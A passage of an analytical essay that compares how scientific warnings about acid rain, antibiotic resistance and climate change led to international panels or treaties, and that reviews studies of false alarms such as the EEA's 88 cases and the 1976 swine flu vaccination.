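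Tolba is the main evidence that a persistent advocate matters, since his letter to the American secretary of state started the discussions that led to the IPCC. Carl Sagan was at least as persistent about nuclear winter and far better known, but no standing body followed. This was probably because Tolba ran a UN agency and could convene governments, while Sagan could mostly address only the public. Tolba's persistence also made him enemies, and he got a panel rather than the treaty he had asked for. Agrawala reports that he had alienated close American allies in Latin America during the ozone talks, which was one reason the United States did not want him to control the climate issue too.

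The climate case best supports the explanation that governance depends on the consent of the most powerful state. American officials proposed that the climate panel be intergovernmental, and their government kept binding targets out of the 1992 climate convention. They also chaired the panel's first working group on responses and, according to Skodvin, reportedly used the position to argue that nothing further was urgent. The UN's AI panel is a counterexample, because its members met in March 2026, a month after the United States voted against appointing them. States also adopted the Cartagena Protocol without the United States as a party. American support was not enough in 1946, when the Soviet Union would not accept the plan for international control of atomic energy.

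Two of these explanations still hold in a narrower form. A host organisation makes it easier to set up a body once governments want one. Binding limits need the consent of the states that would have to change their behaviour, which may not include the most powerful state. Those states are more likely to consent if the change would be a small burden. Both explanations can be tested on cases not used to develop them.

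### Acid rain

In October 1967 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén argued in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that sulphur dioxide from across Europe was making rain and lakes more acidic. Much of the Swedish response was critical, according to *A chronology of global air quality*, but measurements from a European network had shown acidity rising through the 1950s and 1960s. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) describes how Sweden took the matter to the OECD, where most members thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate won them over by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. Eleven countries then traced the pollution and reported in 1977 that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air everywhere in Europe. States adopted a framework convention in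 1979 and, in 1985, a protocol requiring a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions by 1993.

The host organisations mattered about as much as expected. The OECD could coordinate measurements among Western countries, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosted the convention's negotiations, had members from both Cold War blocs. A permanent monitoring programme began in 1977, ten years after Odén's article. Odén relied on a network that had started in Sweden in 1947 to find out how much substances in rain fertilise crops, so the early evidence was a by-product of other research, as it was for carbon dioxide.

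The history of the limits also supports the point about consent. Sweden and Norway suffered much of the damage but could not stop it by cutting their own emissions. The 1979 convention had no numerical limits, which made it acceptable to large emitters such as Britain and West Germany. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was damaging the soil under European forests, and newspapers printed many pictures of dying trees. West Germany then began to support strict controls and joined the countries behind the 30 per cent cut set by the 1985 protocol. Britain and the United States refused to sign. That the protocol was agreed without the United States counts against the idea that limits need the support of the most powerful state.

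The alarm about forests was a focusing event, but it came after the convention. It was often exaggerated, and researchers struggled to show that acid rain was the only cause of the damage, or even the main one in some places. The evidence about lakes and fish was stronger and had been available for years, but West Germany had not acted on it.

Several Eastern European governments accepted the 30 per cent cut, but their emissions did not fall substantially until the communist regimes and much of their industry collapsed around 1990. The dates in the table record when states made promises, so they do not show whether or when those states complied.

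From 1988, negotiators made later agreements more precise by basing them on critical loads, the amounts of pollution that ecosystems can absorb without lasting harm. Countries mapped these loads, and a computer model calculated the cheapest combination of national cuts that would bring pollution closer to the critical loads. The second sulphur protocol, in 1994, used this method to set a separate ceiling for each country. European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80 per cent or more from their peak.

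### Antibiotic resistance

In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) warned that patients who took too little of the drug could breed resistant microbes and pass them on. His evidence was that laboratories could easily produce resistance and doctors had occasionally seen it in patients. A UN coordination group did not recommend an expert panel until 2019, and a consultation on the panel's terms failed the following year, according to Munoz Tellez and Chiara's *Designing an Independent Panel on Evidence for Action on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025). In September 2024 the General Assembly invited four international organisations, for health, food, the environment and animal health, to establish the panel in 2025. The South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (2025) gave 10 December 2025 as the launch date, but that day's event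 only advanced discussions about the panel, according to the organisers' own summary, the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Science to inform Transformative Policies*. In November 2026 the four organisations had draft rules and still expected to set up the panel by the end of the year, according to Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026).

None of the usual factors easily explains the delay. Specialists agree that antimicrobial resistance is dangerous, and a study cited in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 to it. Sally Davies, England's former chief medical officer, has campaigned on it since the early 2010s. A panel would also be cheap compared with the harm.

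There were also enough hosts, and having four may have made things worse. Each organisation has its own members and advisory groups, and the General Assembly told them not to duplicate existing work. Munoz Tellez and Chiara point out that the organisations' governing assemblies met in May, June and December 2025, which left little time for all four to review a proposal before the deadline. By contrast, the WMO and UNEP had only each other to consult when they designed the IPCC.

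The antibiotics panel seems to have lacked a powerful government that wanted it for its own purposes. UNSCEAR and the IPCC had such backers, partly because some officials preferred an assessment to early treaty talks. There was no similar demand to restrict antibiotics by treaty, so nobody needed a panel as an alternative. This explanation is tentative, because the UN's AI panel had no such sponsor either and was still set up less than a year after governments committed to it.

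Consent does help explain why there is no treaty specifically on resistance. Antibiotics are useful everywhere, new ones are scarce, and nearly every country would have to change how doctors prescribe and how farmers treat animals. allAfrica's *Drug-Resistant Bacterial Infections Kill 1m People Annually* reports that the WHO's members approved an updated action plan for the next ten years in May 2026. But governments can adopt such plans without paying for them. According to a draft declaration for a ministers' meeting in Abuja on 6 to 8 December 2026, quoted by Fletcher, only about 10 per cent of national plans have adequate funding.

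The latest published designs would make the panel more independent than the IPCC. A 2025 draft gave decisions to a committee of 30 experts and reduced governments' direct role, according to Global Strategy Lab (2025). Munoz Tellez and Chiara warn that officials may ignore a panel in which governments have no part.

### What larger comparisons found

The Social Learning Group, an international team that included William Clark and Jill Jäger, compared the histories of acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change from 1957 to 1992 in nine countries, the European Community and international organisations. *Learning to Manage Global Environmental Risks* (2001) found that each problem concerned mainly specialists for a long time, usually a decade or more, before public attention rose quickly. It also found that governments and researchers put more effort into assessing risks than into assessing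 possible responses.

The finding about responses fits the ozone case, where the technology panel's work on alternatives helped make much deeper cuts possible. The pattern of slow growth followed by sudden attention is a less reliable guide to other warnings, because the team chose to study three problems that had all already become prominent.

The Global Environmental Assessment project, based at Harvard University from the mid-1990s, studied why some assessments influence decisions and others don't. One of its studies was Agrawala's history of the IPCC. The project also developed the argument that an assessment needs salience, credibility and legitimacy. *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, Clark and others, presents the project's main findings and concludes that influence comes less from the report than from the process of making it, during which scientists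 and officials learn each other's needs and whether to trust each other.

One contributor, Frank Biermann, found that experts in India were suspicious of global assessments that few Indians had worked on, much as Bert Bolin had expected. Another, Stacy VanDeveer, found that the acid rain assessments had less influence in Eastern and Southern Europe than in the north-west, whose scientists had done most to shape them.

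These results help explain whether officials listen, but they are less useful for predicting what governments will give up. Nothing in the record suggests that a better scientific report would have changed the Soviet position on atomic energy in 1946. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba on ozone, gave Agrawala a related reason why the early ozone assessments were not a model for the IPCC. Scientists ran those assessments informally because ozone became a political issue only later, whereas "climate change was born in politics".

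### Warnings that left few records

Nearly all the warnings in these comparisons eventually reached a government. Warnings that nobody took up leave fewer reports and archives and are studied by fewer historians, so a feature that is just as common among them can look like a cause of success.

Suppose governments act on 20 of 100 warnings, and 90 per cent of both the successful and the unsuccessful warnings have a persistent advocate. A historian who studies only the 20 successes will find an advocate behind 18 of them and may conclude that advocates help warnings succeed. But across all 100 warnings, 18 of the 90 with an advocate succeeded and 2 of the 10 without one did, a success rate of 20 per cent in both groups.

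Several early warnings about acid rain were also forgotten. The English chemist Robert Angus Smith used the term in an 1872 book that later researchers almost entirely ignored. In 1927 the Norwegian Knut Dahl suggested that acid water was killing fish. Eville Gorham worked out much of the modern explanation between 1955 and 1963, and recalled that his research met a "thundering silence". Grennfelt and colleagues could trace these earlier warnings because Odén later succeeded. If he had failed too, acid rain would probably not appear in a study of warnings.

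Mistaken warnings can disappear in the same way. Around 1970 some climate scientists thought industrial haze might cool the planet. Agrawala mentions a brief period of interest in this idea, and no institution exists to preserve its history.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

The best-known attempt to count mistaken warnings comes from the European Environment Agency. Its first volume of case studies dealt only with hazards on which governments had acted too late. The editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received none that they thought suitable. For a later volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions:

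- regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk;
- later evidence showed with high confidence, which they defined as at least 67 per cent, that the risk was not real.

Only four cases qualified:

- the American government's plan to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976;
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, required in the United States from 1977;
- American regulators' reluctance to allow the irradiation of food;
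- a decision by the US Department of Agriculture in 1971 to have farmers plant extra maize, in case a crop disease returned.

About a third of the 88 supposed false alarms turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which some American critics had dismissed. The evidence on another third was still uncertain. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only part of the risk, or the proposed remedy would have created a new danger. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

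Four of the 88 cases, or about 5 per cent, were false alarms. If the uncertain cases and the other categories are left out, there are four false alarms and roughly 29 real risks, which raises the share to about 12 per cent. Neither figure reliably shows how often warnings are wrong, because the cases are not a random sample and most came from a few works by critics of regulation.

The definition also excludes false warnings that regulators did not act on. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. Because health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine, Hansen and Tickner classify the case as an unregulated alarm. Their result is therefore about mistaken regulation and provides little evidence of how often people who raise alarms are right.

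Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized the classification itself, as it first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. He argued that its criteria could hide false alarms, because Hansen and colleagues called some risks real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he said, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a disputed statistical association as proof of a cause.

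Cox's objection would lower the count of real risks more than it would raise the count of false alarms, because many of the disputed cases would become uncertain. But counting a case as a false alarm requires strong evidence of safety, which is very hard to obtain, so this method will find few false alarms even if there are many. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

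The swine flu case also shows that a false alarm need not be a bad decision. In early 1976, 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford's government set aside $135 million for vaccine. About 40 million people received it, the epidemic never came, and the programme itself led to some deaths. The pandemic of 1968 had cost the American economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the money was well spent as long as the chance of a pandemic was above

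135 million ÷ 3.9 billion ≈ 3.5 per cent

If the vaccine prevented only half the loss, the chance had to be about 7 per cent. This calculation leaves out the harm done by the vaccinations. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which would have avoided that harm. Officials feared they could not distribute it in time, because in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses had been given before the main outbreaks.
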